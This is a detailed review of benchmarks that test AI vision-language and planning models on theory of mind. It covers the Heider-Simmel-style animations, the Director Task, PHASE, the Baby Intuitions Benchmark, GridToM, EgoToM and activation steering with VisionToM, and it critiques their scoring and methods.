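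The appropriateness score is the more informative of the two. When the video is reversed, a triangle that was coaxed out of a box goes into it, so a model that followed the events should have told a different story and matched the original plot less well. Reversal had disrupted the stories of Heider and Simmel's viewers, but the models' descriptions fitted the plot no worse, probably because the models had made little use of the order of events in the original. Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that the models are largely insensitive to the direction of time and may be matching familiar patterns of movement. However, appropriateness was already near 1 out of 3, so it had little room to fall.

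The same four models then saw only a single frame from the middle of each clip. Intentionality on the mental-state clips fell to 1.96 and appropriateness to 0.73, so the models kept roughly 70% of both scores without seeing any movement. The larger change was on the random clips, where intentionality rose from 0.98 to 1.48 and appropriateness fell from 2.19 to 1.00. The other fifteen frames mainly helped the models recognise when the triangles were not interacting.

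Intentionality scores should be highest on the mental-state clips, lower on the goal-directed ones and lowest on the random ones. None of the nine models had median scores in this order until the frames were numbered, when five did: Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Qwen 3.5 Plus and the two Gemini models. Zhang and colleagues infer that these five had trouble working out the order of unnumbered frames, and that the other four had some further difficulty.

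However, the nine models' averages on the mental-state clips hardly moved, going from 2.25 to 2.31 for intentionality and from 0.95 to 0.94 for appropriateness. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reached the expected order because they attributed less to the triangles in the other two types of clip, not because their medians on the mental-state clips rose. Three of the five models also hardly reacted to reversed frames, which is hard to reconcile with a real grasp of the frames' order. The numbers may have made the grid easier to read as one animation without enabling the models to follow its plot.

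### Stills in place of video

Movement is the only evidence in these clips, and a grid of stills removes much of it. The speed of a triangle matters to human viewers, and *Kinematics and observer-animator kinematic similarity predict mental state attribution* links the way the shapes move to the mental states people attribute to them. The frames in the grid are more than a second apart, so it can miss a hesitation or a quick nudge that people in the 2002 study saw. Part of the gap between those people and the models may therefore come from the format.

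Zhang and colleagues checked the grid against real video with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the nine models. On three clips, the scores from the grid were 85.8% similar to those from the video, with about an eighth as many tokens. But scores from the same grid at full resolution were only 48.2% similar, and those from a grid of 64 small frames were 41.0% similar. Because similarity varied so much with the size and number of frames, these results are weak support for any one format. Similarity also doesn't measure whether the model did better or worse with video.

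### Judges, wording and familiar clips

People scored the human participants' answers, and three language models acted as judges of the models' answers. Before the main test, the judges scored fourteen published examples and came within half a point of the expected score on all of them. Leaving out the scores that a judge gave to a model from its own company did not change the median intentionality score for any type of clip. Zhang and colleagues found that an early version of the judges' instructions included the score people typically get, so they removed it and had everything scored again.

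No human raters scored the nine models' descriptions, so the judges may still have differed in strictness from the raters of 2002. Scores on the control clips hint at such a difference. The models scored higher for appropriateness than either group of people on the goal-directed clips, and much higher on the random ones. The models may really have described drifting more plainly than people do. But if the judges were simply more generous than the 2002 raters, the models' 0.94 on the mental-state clips is also too high.

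A model can also score low on intentionality because it describes things literally. When prompted to say what happens in a clip, it may write that one triangle approaches the other, even if it could have answered a question about persuasion. Zhang and colleagues did not use the multiple-choice version of the test, in which the model chooses whether a clip shows random, physical or mental interaction. That version would distinguish a literal style from a failure to infer mental states.

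Researchers have described these clips in print for a quarter of a century, often naming the themes. A model that recognised two triangles and a box could therefore mention coaxing without working it out from the movement. This might help explain why so much of the score remained with a single frame, though it cannot explain why the scores are low. New animations with unpublished plots would test this explanation.

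### The Director Task

Zhang and colleagues gave the same nine models a second psychological test, which uses still pictures and written instructions. Three coloured blocks of different sizes stand on a table. A figure called the director stands on the far side, and a partition hides one block from the director but not from the model. If the director asks for the largest block and the largest is hidden, the model should choose the largest one the director can see.

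The models correctly identified which blocks the director sees 71.3% of the time, but they chose the correct block to move only 12.0% of the time. In 77.8% of cases they chose the hidden block. Seven models chose correctly in none of the twelve scenes, Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and Gemini 3.0 Pro in all twelve. All seven models that Zhang and colleagues retested without a partition chose correctly, so the failures do not come from misunderstanding "largest". When the researchers asked both questions in the same prompt, accuracy on the move rose to 59.3%, though GPT-5.4 stayed at zero.

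To compare models with people, Zhang and colleagues subtract the share of correct moves from the share of correct answers about what the director sees. The difference is about 0.44 for typically developing adults, 0.34 for autistic adults and 0.59 for the models. Eight of the nine models are closer to the typically developing adults on this measure, but closer to the autistic adults on the triangle animations. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models do not match any single human profile and that one test of theory of mind is not enough.

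The advice is sensible, but the measure is a poor basis for it. For the seven models that never moved the right block, the difference equals their score on the question about what the director sees, so the better a model does on that question, the less it looks like an adult. Kimi K2.6 got five of twelve right on the director's view and none on the move, and on this measure it is almost identical to a typical adult. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes and is closest to the autistic adults, a result Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is an artefact. When they add children and adolescents to the comparison, six of the nine models are closest to one of those groups instead.

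The raw scores are a better reason to use more than one test. Gemini 3.5 Flash came closest to typically developing adults on the triangles but failed every scene when it had to act on the director's view. Gemini 3.0 Pro solved every scene but came fourth on the triangles.

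## Animations whose characters have known goals: PHASE and the Baby Intuitions Benchmark

Designers drew the triangles' movements in the Frith-Happé clips to suggest coaxing or mocking, but the triangles have no goals. A computer program can instead give a shape a goal, such as moving a ball to the red corner, and calculate its movements from that goal. Because the program specifies the goal, nobody has to interpret the clip to determine the correct answer. The program can also produce any number of new clips whose descriptions are not in any model's training data.

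### Two agents and 36 goals

*Grounding Social Perception in Intuitive Physics* (Ying, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced PHASE (Physically Grounded Abstract Social Events), a set of 500 clips in the style of Heider and Simmel's film. Each clip shows two agents, drawn as trapezoids, on a flat surface with walls, coloured circles and a coloured square in each corner. A physics engine calculates how everything moves and collides. The agents differ in size and strength, so one may be able to drag a circle that the other can't. Each agent sees only part of the scene and may have to search for a circle before moving it.

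There are 36 simple goals. In 32 of them, an agent wants to get one of the four things that can move (two circles and the two agents) to or away from one of the four squares. The other four are to approach or escape from one of the agents.

The relation between the agents depends on their goals. They are friendly if they share a goal and neutral if their goals are unrelated. They are adversarial if they want the same circle in different places, or if one wants to stop the other from succeeding. PHASE has 200 friendly, 108 neutral and 192 adversarial clips. In one friendly clip, the green agent is too big to get past a barrier, so the red one brings the circle out and the two carry it to the yellow square together. A viewer who didn't notice that the green agent couldn't get past the barrier might think it was leaving the work to the red one.

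To check whether the program's agents move naturally, Ying and colleagues had three people use a keyboard to steer agents towards the same kinds of goals. Other viewers rated how likely people would be to behave as the agents did. The human-controlled clips averaged 4.06 out of 5, and the PHASE clips averaged 3.98.

A programmed goal causes an agent's movement, but a viewer can't always infer the goal from the movement. An agent that drags a circle out of the yellow corner towards the red one may want the circle in the red corner or just out of the yellow one. In the main experiment, 200 people watched ten clips each and chose from a list of goals. They picked the programmed goal 78% of the time and the right relation between the agents 89% of the time. Guessing would give about 3% and 33%.

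### Inverse planning

An agent that wants to put a circle in the red corner plans a route and follows it. Inverse planning works backwards from the route to the goal that would best explain it. Ying and colleagues built a model called SIMPLE (Simulation, Planning and Local Estimation) that does this for two agents at once. Each of its hypotheses (*h*) specifies the agents' goals (*g<sub>i</sub>* and *g<sub>j</sub>*), their attitudes to each other (*α<sub>ij</sub>* and *α<sub>ji</sub>*) and their strengths (*f<sub>i</sub>* and *f<sub>j</sub>*).

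1. It proposes 15 hypotheses, using a quick rule that favours goals the agents reached or came closer to.
2. For each hypothesis, it simulates the clip. A planner chooses what agents with those goals would do, and a physics engine calculates the result.
3. It compares the simulated paths with the observed ones.
4. It picks a short stretch of the clip, usually one where the simulation was far off, and proposes a new hypothesis from that stretch alone. The better the new hypothesis fits the whole clip, the more likely the model is to keep it.

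The model goes through six rounds of this. It is estimating the posterior, which is the probability of a hypothesis given the observed paths *s*:

*P*(*h* | *s*) ∝ *P*(*s* | *h*) *P*(*g<sub>i</sub>*) *P*(*g<sub>j</sub>*) *P*(*α<sub>ij</sub>*, *α<sub>ji</sub>*) *P*(*f<sub>i</sub>*) *P*(*f<sub>j</sub>*)

The first term on the right is the likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis predicts the paths. The others are priors, or how probable each guess was before the clip started. SIMPLE calculates the likelihood as

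*P*(*s* | *h*) = *e*<sup>−*βD*</sup>

where *D* is the distance between the observed and simulated states, added up over every time step, and *β* is a constant set to 0.05.

Suppose an agent is pushing a circle along a wall, and only two goals are possible, the red corner and the blue corner. The simulated path to the red corner stays close to the real one, with a total distance of 20 between them. The path to the blue corner turns off early, giving a total of 60. The likelihoods are *e*<sup>−1</sup> ≈ 0.37 and *e*<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 0.05. If both goals were equally probable beforehand, the posterior for red is 0.37 / (0.37 + 0.05), or about 0.88. If blue had been three times as probable as red beforehand, the posterior for red would still be 0.71.

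### Why a tug-of-war looks like teamwork

SIMPLE was more accurate on both goals and relations than Gemini 2.5 Pro, SocialGNN (a neural network trained on PHASE clips) and a version of inverse planning without physics. It also matched the distribution of people's answers most closely, with a correlation of 0.82 for goals and 0.78 for relations. The other three models' correlations were all below 0.6.

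The correlation may understate how well Gemini infers goals. The prompt required exactly ten goals for each agent, with probabilities, and illustrated the format with values such as 0.12 and 0.11. A model that copied these nearly equal probabilities would match people's answers poorly even if its first choice was right. But Gemini was also inaccurate on the clips in which the agents compete for a circle, and accuracy depends only on the first choice.

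SocialGNN did worst on the relations in those competing clips, getting none right. It represents each frame as a set of points, with links between things that touch or are close together. When two agents grip a circle and pull it towards different corners, all three move as a unit, just as they do when the agents carry it together. A model that relies on which things move together will therefore classify both as cooperation.

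A simulation distinguishes cooperation from competition. Two agents who both wanted the circle in the yellow corner would move it there steadily. In a tug-of-war, the circle jerks back and forth, far from any path that a shared goal would produce, so every hypothesis with a shared goal gets a low likelihood. SIMPLE recognised 91% of the competing pairs as adversarial.

SIMPLE was less accurate at inferring the rivals' goals, identifying 59% correctly in these clips against 76% for people. In one clip, green steals a circle from red to take it to a different square, but SIMPLE assigned much of the probability to green wanting to spoil red's plan. Ying and colleagues point out that once two agents are locked together, it is hard to tell from their positions where either is heading, and that the moments before contact are often more informative. On the other types of clip, SIMPLE's goal accuracy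 did not differ significantly from people's, but with only 100 test clips across four types, a sizeable difference could go undetected.

The version without physics uses only information about whether things touch, are attached, are close or are on a square. It could recognise when two agents were neither helping nor hindering each other, but it identified only 35% of their goals. Knowing how heavy a circle is and how hard an agent can push helps to distinguish an agent trying to move the circle from one that has merely bumped into it.

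### Measuring surprise instead of asking

PHASE still relies on words, since people choose from a written list and Gemini received a page of instructions. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic et al., 2021) removes words from the question and the answer so that both infants and machines can take the test.

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark uses a method from infant research called violation of expectation. Babies tend to look longer at events that surprise them, so a researcher can show two endings to the same story and time how long the baby looks at each. In an experiment by Amanda Woodward (1998), infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left rather than a bear on the right. The toys then changed places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left again, now for the bear, than when it reached right for the ball. They seemed to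 have understood that the ball was the goal of the reach.

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark has five tasks. Each episode has eight familiarisation trials, which establish how an agent behaves, and one test trial with an expected or an unexpected ending. The agents are plain shapes that move around a grid, seen from above.

- *Preference* copies Woodward's experiment. An agent keeps going to one of two objects, the objects swap places, and the agent should follow the one it prefers.
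- *Multi-agent* tests whether the observer ties a preference to the agent that showed it. A newcomer may choose either object.
- *Inaccessible goal* blocks off the preferred object. Going to the other one should be surprising only if the preferred one is still within reach.
- *Efficiency* removes or moves a barrier that the agent used to walk around. The agent should now take the shorter path, unless it was already making pointless detours during familiarisation.
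- *Instrumental action* shows an agent fetching a key to remove a barrier around an object. It should ignore the key when the barrier is not in its way.

The unexpected ending usually looks more like the familiarisation trials than the expected ending does. In the preference task, for example, the unexpected ending shows the agent taking its old path to the old place. An observer who only matched movements would be surprised by the expected ending instead.

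Gandhi and colleagues used a neural network's prediction error in place of an infant's looking time. The network predicts the agent's next move or the next frame, and its largest error in a clip counts as its surprise. It gets a pair of endings right if the unexpected one produces the larger error, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Because there is no question, no wording can give the answer away. But testing a vision-language model in the usual way would mean asking it which ending is odder, and the wording of that question could hint at the answer.

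### Networks, infants and a Bayesian solution

The table shows the percentage of pairs that three neural networks got right, along with the scores of a later Bayesian model. Two of the networks predict the agent's next action, and one of these is recurrent, processing the frames in order. The third predicts the next frame of the video. All three trained on thousands of simpler episodes, all with expected endings. Indented rows are parts of the task above them.

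| | Action network | Recurrent action network | Video network | Bayesian model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 | 99.7 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 | 99.7 |
| Efficiency | 88.8 | 82.5 | 83.1 | 96.0 |
| – agent that made detours from the start | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 | 96.6 |
| Instrumental action | 67.0 | 77.9 | 79.9 | 98.5 |
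| – barrier sometimes blocks the object | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 | 99.7 |

The simple action network scored far below chance on preference because it predicted that the agent would return to the old place. The other two tended to predict that the agent would go to the nearer object. All three had learned that agents take short paths to objects, which explains their high overall scores on efficiency. The recurrent and video networks also predicted short paths for agents that had wandered during familiarisation. On the instrumental task, they did well when there was no barrier and the agent could go straight to the object, and much worse when the correct prediction depended on whether the agent needed the key.

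Two years later, the same group showed the animations to 11-month-olds over Zoom, with just under 50 infants on each task in the main experiment (Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023, *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*). The infants looked longer at the unexpected ending when an agent abandoned its preferred object and when an efficient agent took a needless detour. On the other four tasks (the researchers counted efficient and inefficient agents as separate tasks), their looking times did not clearly differ between endings.

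This doesn't prove that infants lack the other expectations. As Stojnić and colleagues note, a new agent may attract attention simply because it is new, and the key was a tool the infants had never handled. Infants had succeeded in earlier experiments with live actors and more familiar objects. But the benchmark's correct answers for those tasks rest on the earlier experiments, so a model that scores 99% on all five tasks matches a theory of what infants know, which goes well beyond what these infants showed.

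The infants' expectations may even differ from the benchmark's answer key on one task. Stojnić and colleagues conclude that infants expect efficient movement even from agents that have made pointless detours, whereas the benchmark treats such agents as unpredictable. Their evidence is thin because the infants' looking times for these agents did not differ significantly between the two endings. The researchers rely instead on finding no significant difference between this task and the one with efficient agents.

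None of the three networks resembled the infants. Across the six tasks, the networks' typical error in matching the infants ranged from 0.30 to 0.49, while an imaginary observer equally surprised by every ending would have had an error of 0.14. The infants themselves often reacted similarly to both endings, which favored the imaginary observer in this comparison. Hein and Diepold, in *Comparing Intuitions about Agents’ Goals, Preferences and Actions in Human Infants*, later found that a video transformer, a newer type of network, matched the infants more closely.

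The Bayesian model in the table comes from *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues, 2022). It also uses inverse planning, but it carries what it has learned about an agent from one trial to the next. It estimates which object each agent prefers and how efficiently the agent moves. For example, if the model starts with one imaginary visit to each of two objects and the agent then visits the blue one eight times, the estimated chance that the agent will choose blue next rises from 1/2 to 9/10.

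The model represents an agent's efficiency with a parameter, here called *b*. The chance that the agent makes a particular move is proportional to *e*<sup>−*bc*</sup>, where *c* is the number of steps needed to reach the goal by way of that move. With *b* = 1, a move that makes the route two steps longer is about a seventh as likely as the best one. With *b* = 0, the agent moves at random. After eight trials of aimless detours, the model infers a low value of *b*, so another detour is no longer surprising.

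The model rates an ending as implausible if it forces a large change in the model's estimate of the agent's goal or efficiency, or if it was very improbable. The model avoids the networks' mistake on preference because, when the agent takes a familiar path back to the old place, the goal that best explains that path has changed.

*AGENT* (2021) applies the same method to 8,400 3D animations. Its four scenarios cover preferences, efficient movement, obstacles that the viewer can't see at first, and how much effort an agent will put into reaching a goal. Adults scored 0.91. The benchmark tests models on types of scene left out of their training, and compares inverse planning with a neural network. *AGENT* concludes that a model needs some representation of how agents plan, either learned or built in.

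### Woodward's experiment for vision-language models

None of the infant-style tests described so far involved a vision-language model. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (Treger and Ullman, 2025) adapted Woodward's experiment for eight of these models, including several from 2026 that appear in a revised version of the paper. In half of the 200 videos, an animate actor such as a girl or a dog moves to one of two objects. The objects then swap places, and the viewer picks the more likely next picture. The correct picture shows the actor going to the same object in its new place. In the other half, a pendulum knocks something like a ball towards one of the objects. The ball has no preferences, so the correct picture shows it going to the same place as before.

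Each of 200 adults watched one video. The models received two frames per second, up to ten frames in total, with written instructions. There were 100 videos of each kind, so each score is both a count and a percentage.

| | Animate actor | Inanimate actor |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 75 | 81 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 85 | 88 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 | 58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63 | 90 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53 | 50 |
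| Qwen VL Max | 48 | 49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 41 | 47 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 | 94 |
| GPT-4o | 35 | 60 |

The two columns have to be read together, because a model that treated animate and inanimate actors alike would have scores adding up to about 100. For example, a model that always chose the old place would score 0 with animate actors and 100 with inanimate ones. The sum is between 95 and 103 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Qwen VL Max and GPT-4o, and 88 for Gemini 3.1 Flash. It is 156 for people, 153 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 173 for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Claude Opus 4.6's sum is 131, so it does distinguish the two kinds of actor, but it leans heavily towards the old place, while GPT-5.2 leans towards the old object.

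Treger and Ullman conclude that the models, unlike infants, don't infer what follows from an actor being animate. All eight models could tell animate from inanimate actors, with an average accuracy of 98%. But according to the paper's discussion, six scored only 35 to 53 on predicting what animate actors would do, although its table lists five in that range. The conclusion fits the older models well, but not Qwen 3.5 Plus, which scored above people on both kinds of video, although the differences were not statistically significant.

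The answer key is also weaker here than in PHASE. No program gave the girl a lasting desire for the cake, and the viewer sees her approach it only once rather than eight times. She might just as easily like the left side of the room, or want the other object next. A quarter of the adults chose the picture in which she returned to the same place, and their answer is hard to call wrong.

### Structure supplied in advance

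The inverse-planning models did well partly because their builders gave them so much information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues supplied their model with the state of the grid world, including where everything was, and with rules for how agents move and what keys do. SIMPLE starts from the paths of the agents and circles, not from pixels, and has a list of the possible goals and a physics engine. It also appears to test its hypotheses with the same simulator that generated the clips, so its assumptions about how the agents plan are correct by design, an advantage nobody has when watching real people. Ying and colleagues describe SIMPLE as needing no training, but a small network trained on PHASE clips supplies its first guesses about the agents' strength.

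On this view, the high scores show that inverse planning works once somebody has set up the problem, which may be the harder part. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that such models take more work in advance, and more still as environments become more realistic. They add that a variant of their model that first converted 3D scenes into symbols performed about as well, so the model didn't need access to the grid, though it still needed the rules.

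Defenders of these models can answer that people also start with some built-in knowledge. *Dangerous Ground* reports that infants of 12 to 15 months expect others to avoid danger, where the danger is the height of a possible fall. Infants also infer that an agent values a goal more if it takes a greater risk to reach it, even when they have never seen anyone fall. The researchers take this as evidence that infants have a model of how others plan and use it to work backward from actions to goals. If so, built-in planning isn't an unfair advantage, because it is a hypothesis about how the human mind works.

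The comparison models also had help. Gemini's prompt listed the kinds of objects, the rules about walls and all 36 goals, and the networks in the Baby Intuitions Benchmark saw thousands of practice episodes. The version of SIMPLE without physics was given the goals and a simplified form of planning but still failed to match people, so having some structure provided is not enough. The full version of SIMPLE had an engine that calculates what happens when an object hits a wall, while Gemini was only given descriptions, such as that bigger objects are heavier. SIMPLE's lead over Gemini is therefore weak evidence about which would cope better with an unfamiliar scene.

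A more general complaint is that each model covers only one situation. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, compare such models to circuit diagrams, no one of which is the theory of electromagnetism. They propose treating a theory of mind as a small programming language with words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks", in which a separate program can describe each situation. Their example, a working language called memo, keeps the rules about minds separate from facts about mazes or noughts and crosses, so each model doesn't need its own theory of mind. Applying this approach to video would still require a person or system to watch the video and write the program.

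A network might also learn the structure. In another experiment by Treger and Ullman, one network received each actor with the label "animate" or "non-animate", without anything explaining the labels. After training on 320 examples, it predicted the actors' movements perfectly, while an otherwise identical network without the labels reached about 80%. In a later version, the network had to learn the labels itself, based on whether the actor had moved on its own in two extra frames. It did so easily and then predicted the movements almost perfectly. A network that received the same frames but skipped this step reached only 85%, even with the largest training set. So a programmer didn't need to label the actors but had still decided that the network should learn about animacy first.

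## False beliefs shown in video: GridToM and EgoToM

Inverse planning can recover a goal because an agent that wants something moves towards it. Beliefs are harder to recover. If a woman correctly believes that her lunch is in the fridge, she walks to the fridge, and anyone who knows where the lunch is could predict this without considering her beliefs. A prediction based on her belief differs from one based on the lunch's actual location only when her belief is false. To attribute a false belief to her, the observer has to work out which events she saw and which she missed.

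A written story can tell the reader both that something changed and that a character missed it, as in "Ann moved the marble while Sally was out." In a silent video, the observer has to judge from positions, doors and lines of sight whether a character could have seen an event, and sometimes the footage is ambiguous. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from MMToM-QA, a 2024 benchmark with simulated household videos, in which the video alone does not show whether a person noticed a plate. The paper introduces its own benchmark, GridToM, set in a much simpler world that avoids this ambiguity.

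### One scene, frame by frame

GridToM's videos show a grid from above, with a corridor, three coloured rooms and two agents drawn as triangles. An agent in a room can see everything outside it if the door is open, and nothing outside it if the door is closed. One 36-frame example has two versions. In both, the white triangle changes rooms while the yellow one is in the green room, but the yellow triangle shuts the green room's door in only one of them.

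| By frame | What happens | Where white is | Yellow's belief if its door is shut | Yellow's belief if its door is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | White enters the red room and shuts the door while yellow watches | Red | Red | Red |
| 19 | Yellow enters the green room | Red | Red | Red |
| 36 | White moves to the purple room | Purple | Red | Purple |

A first-order question is about what a character believes the facts to be. Here, the question is whether yellow thinks white is in the red or purple room at the end. With the door shut, yellow doesn't see white move, so the correct answer is "red". A model that answers "purple" has given white's actual location, which is visible in the full view of the grid, instead of yellow's belief. With the door open, yellow sees the move, so "purple" is correct, and a model that answers "red" has wrongly treated yellow as mistaken. A model that always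 names the old room would get full marks on a test with only the shut-door version.

A second-order question is about a belief about someone else's belief, in this case which room white thinks yellow thinks white is in. White sees the green door on its way out of the red room, so the answer is red if the door is shut and purple if it is open. (The paper's printed example has these two answers the wrong way round. People scored 99.9% on such questions, so the mistake is probably confined to the example.)

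In some videos, white sees a shut door, but yellow opens it at that moment and watches white leave. The correct answer is still red, because white doesn't know that yellow saw it leave. A model that answers "purple" may have reported either white's real location or yellow's real belief, and the answer alone doesn't show which. In other videos, white sees an open door just as yellow shuts it. The correct answer is then purple, which is also white's real location, so a model that only reports where white is gets it right.

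### People and models on GridToM

GridToM has 1,296 videos in matched pairs, one showing a true belief and the other a false belief. Each video comes with a written account, and the dataset also records what each agent can see throughout. Models get an overhead view, so without the written account they have to work out what the yellow agent saw. In the open-door version, the account states that the yellow agent "can see everything happening outside the green room".

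Li and colleagues used 500 samples for testing. Twelve people answered 100 each, and models from 2023 to 2025 received seven frames per video. The table shows the percentage of first-order questions answered correctly for true beliefs, for false beliefs, and for both versions of a pair.

| | Video and text | Video only | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 99.9 / 99.9 / 99.8 | 84.6 / 99.8 / 84.6 | 98.0 / 98.1 / 96.6 |
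| GPT-4o | 6.2 / 100.0 / 6.2 | 69.6 / 30.4 / 5.6 | 14.2 / 100.0 / 14.2 |
| Doubao 1.5 Vision Pro | 16.8 / 100.0 / 16.8 | 46.6 / 55.8 / 7.2 | – |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Small | 68.4 / 43.8 / 13.4 | 55.6 / 44.0 / 2.8 | – |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 26.6 / 97.0 / 23.6 | 52.2 / 48.6 / 5.2 | 48.6 / 66.2 / 14.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 53.2 / 42.8 / 0.8 | 50.8 / 48.2 / 0.4 | 40.8 / 56.4 / 0.0 |

With text, GPT-4o solved every false-belief item and almost no true-belief ones. On the true-belief items, it nearly always named the old room, even though yellow could see the move according to the text. Li and colleagues suspect that it had learned the pattern of false-belief stories too well. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar failure in an older text model, GPT-3.5, which passed a standard false-belief story about the contents of a bag but failed when the bag was transparent. GPT-4V made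 the opposite error on MMToM-QA, doing very well on true beliefs but failing systematically on false ones, according to *Are Vision Language Models Cross-Cultural Theory of Mind Reasoners?* (2025).

GPT-4o's true-belief score rose to 69.6% without text, but the scores on whole pairs contradict Li and colleagues' interpretation of this as a sign that the video supplied useful spatial information. The correct answer differs between the two versions of a pair, and GPT-4o gave the same answer to both on about 89% of pairs, so it got exactly one right in each of those. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time, but no model managed more than 7.2% from video alone, because the models' answers hardly changed with the door.

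People also did worse without text, but only on true beliefs. Li and colleagues had told them that closed doors block an agent's view, but some people doubted that an open door would let the agent see everything outside, as it does in the grid world. Their errors reflect the grid's odd rules more than difficulty with beliefs.

The models may have missed the door, which fills one square of the grid. Li and colleagues checked basic perception with questions about the agents' colours and the rooms they entered. GPT-4o answered 75.9% of these correctly, and people answered 99.9% correctly. None of the questions covered whether the green door was open, the one detail on which the belief depends. Adding that question would distinguish a model that didn't see the door from one that saw it but drew no conclusion.

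Models can also fail to track objects. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) tested models on short videos in which three identical cups or cards change places five times. Gemini 3 Pro found the right one 34% of the time, about the same as guessing (33%). A version of the open model Molmo2, trained to write out each object's path before answering, scored above 90%. GridToM's coloured triangles are easier to follow, but in a silent Sally and Ann video with two identical boxes, a model could lose track of which box is which before it had to infer anyone's belief.

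Some language models did well when the same scenes were described in text. Doubao 1.5 Pro got every first-order pair right, and DeepSeek-V3 got 84.4% right. Second-order questions were harder for the models. Given both video and text, the best model got 17.1% of those pairs right, compared with 99.8% for people.

### First-person video in EgoToM

*EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) uses real-life video instead of grids. Its 785 clips come from Ego4D, a large collection of footage from head-worn cameras, with written narrations of each action. The questions are about the wearer's goal, belief or next actions at a particular moment.

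GPT-4 Turbo wrote the correct answers from the narration of the whole clip, including what the wearer did after the moment in question, and the wrong answers from the earlier part only. The researchers removed questions that a language model could often answer without any context, then checked the rest by hand. This left 351 questions about goals, 334 about beliefs and 354 about actions.

EgoToM prompted GPT-4 Turbo for beliefs about "object states or task progress". In the prompt's example, a person trims a thread with scissors and passes it through a needle because they believe the thread is too thick for the needle's eye. Such a belief doesn't have to be false. The camera also shows roughly what the wearer sees, so the observer seldom has to separate their own viewpoint from the wearer's. Someone who has followed the sewing can often answer by judging the state of the thread. EgoToM's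 belief questions therefore test how closely a model follows a task, and a model could do well on them but still fail the scene with the green door.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Guessing gives 33% on goals and 25% on the others. In *Video-Only ToM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) read the figures for people and GPT-4 Turbo off the original charts and added the newer model in the last row.

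| | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, last 30 seconds of video | 88 | 72 | 78 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, full narration | 85 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, frames from the full clip | 83 | 45 | 42 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, narration of the last 5 seconds | 68 | 44 | 36 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, frames from the last 5 seconds | 85 | 51 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, frames from the full clip | 91.5 | 51.3 | 55.6 |

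Liu and colleagues cite EgoToM as a benchmark on which scores drop significantly when models get only video. Their own figures show a drop of two points for GPT-4 Turbo, which did better with frames than with narration when given only the last five seconds. A frame can show the camera wearer reaching for scissors even if the narrator didn't mention it. The large gap on EgoToM is between models and people, although only four people took part.

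People may have had an advantage over models on the action questions because the narrators' timestamps are imprecise. The next action has sometimes already begun in the last frames, and Li, Veerabadran and colleagues suspect that people noticed this more often than models did.

### How VisionToM changes a model's activations

The GridToM team later tried to improve such scores without retraining the model. Their method, VisionToM, adds steering vectors to the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. It acts on attention heads, small units in each layer that gather information from different parts of the input. Liu and colleagues calculate two corrections for each head.

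To compute the visual correction, the researchers first damage each video using an algorithm that makes tiny changes to the pixels, chosen to push the model towards a wrong answer. They subtract the head's activations for the damaged video from those for the original and average the difference over many examples. Adding this average should move the model towards what it computes from an undamaged video.

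To correct the model's reasoning, VisionToM keeps the video fixed and pairs the question with either the correct answer or a wrong one. Because wrong answers differ from each other, it sorts their activations into clusters and trains a small network for each cluster to predict the shift towards the correct answer. For a new question, it finds the nearest cluster and uses that cluster's network.

Simple classifiers, called probes, then identify the heads whose activations best separate the good examples from the bad. Liu and colleagues steer the top 64. If *a* is the output of such a head, it becomes

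*a* + *α*(*δ<sub>V</sub>* + *δ<sub>T</sub>*)

where *δ<sub>V</sub>* is the visual correction, *δ<sub>T</sub>* the reasoning correction and *α* the strength, set to 1. The addition happens before the layer combines its heads' outputs, and the model's own weights stay the same. They used 30% of EgoToM to find the corrections and the other 70% to test them.

| | Goals | Beliefs | Next actions |
|---|---|---|---|
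| LLaVA-NeXT-Video 7B | 61.5 → 74.5 | 38.9 → 45.3 | 24.0 → 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.9 → 88.9 | 35.6 → 42.0 | 31.1 → 37.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 87.0 → 91.5 | 43.6 → 59.8 | 37.1 → 57.3 |

In the two smaller models, the gains on beliefs came mostly from the reasoning correction. In LLaVA, the visual correction alone raised the goal score to 73.2% but the belief score only to 39.2%. The 72B model made its large gain on beliefs only with both corrections. It reached 50.9% with the reasoning correction alone and 45.3% with the visual one alone.

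On MMToM-QA, whose questions have two options, Qwen2.5-VL 7B went from 47.0% to 70.7% on beliefs and from 29.3% to 62.0% on goals, using video only. The gain on goals is large partly because the starting score was far below the 50% expected from guessing. If the model always chose one of the two options, reversing its original answers on goals would have scored 70.7%, which is higher than the 62.0% it reached. The belief score combines true and false beliefs, so it doesn't show whether the model improved on false ones.

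An earlier version of the method, tested on GridToM, had a smaller effect. With video only, it raised LLaVA's score on first-order pairs from 0.4% to 16.4% and Qwen2-VL's from 5.2% to 18.6%, both still below chance.

### Whether steering reveals a belief

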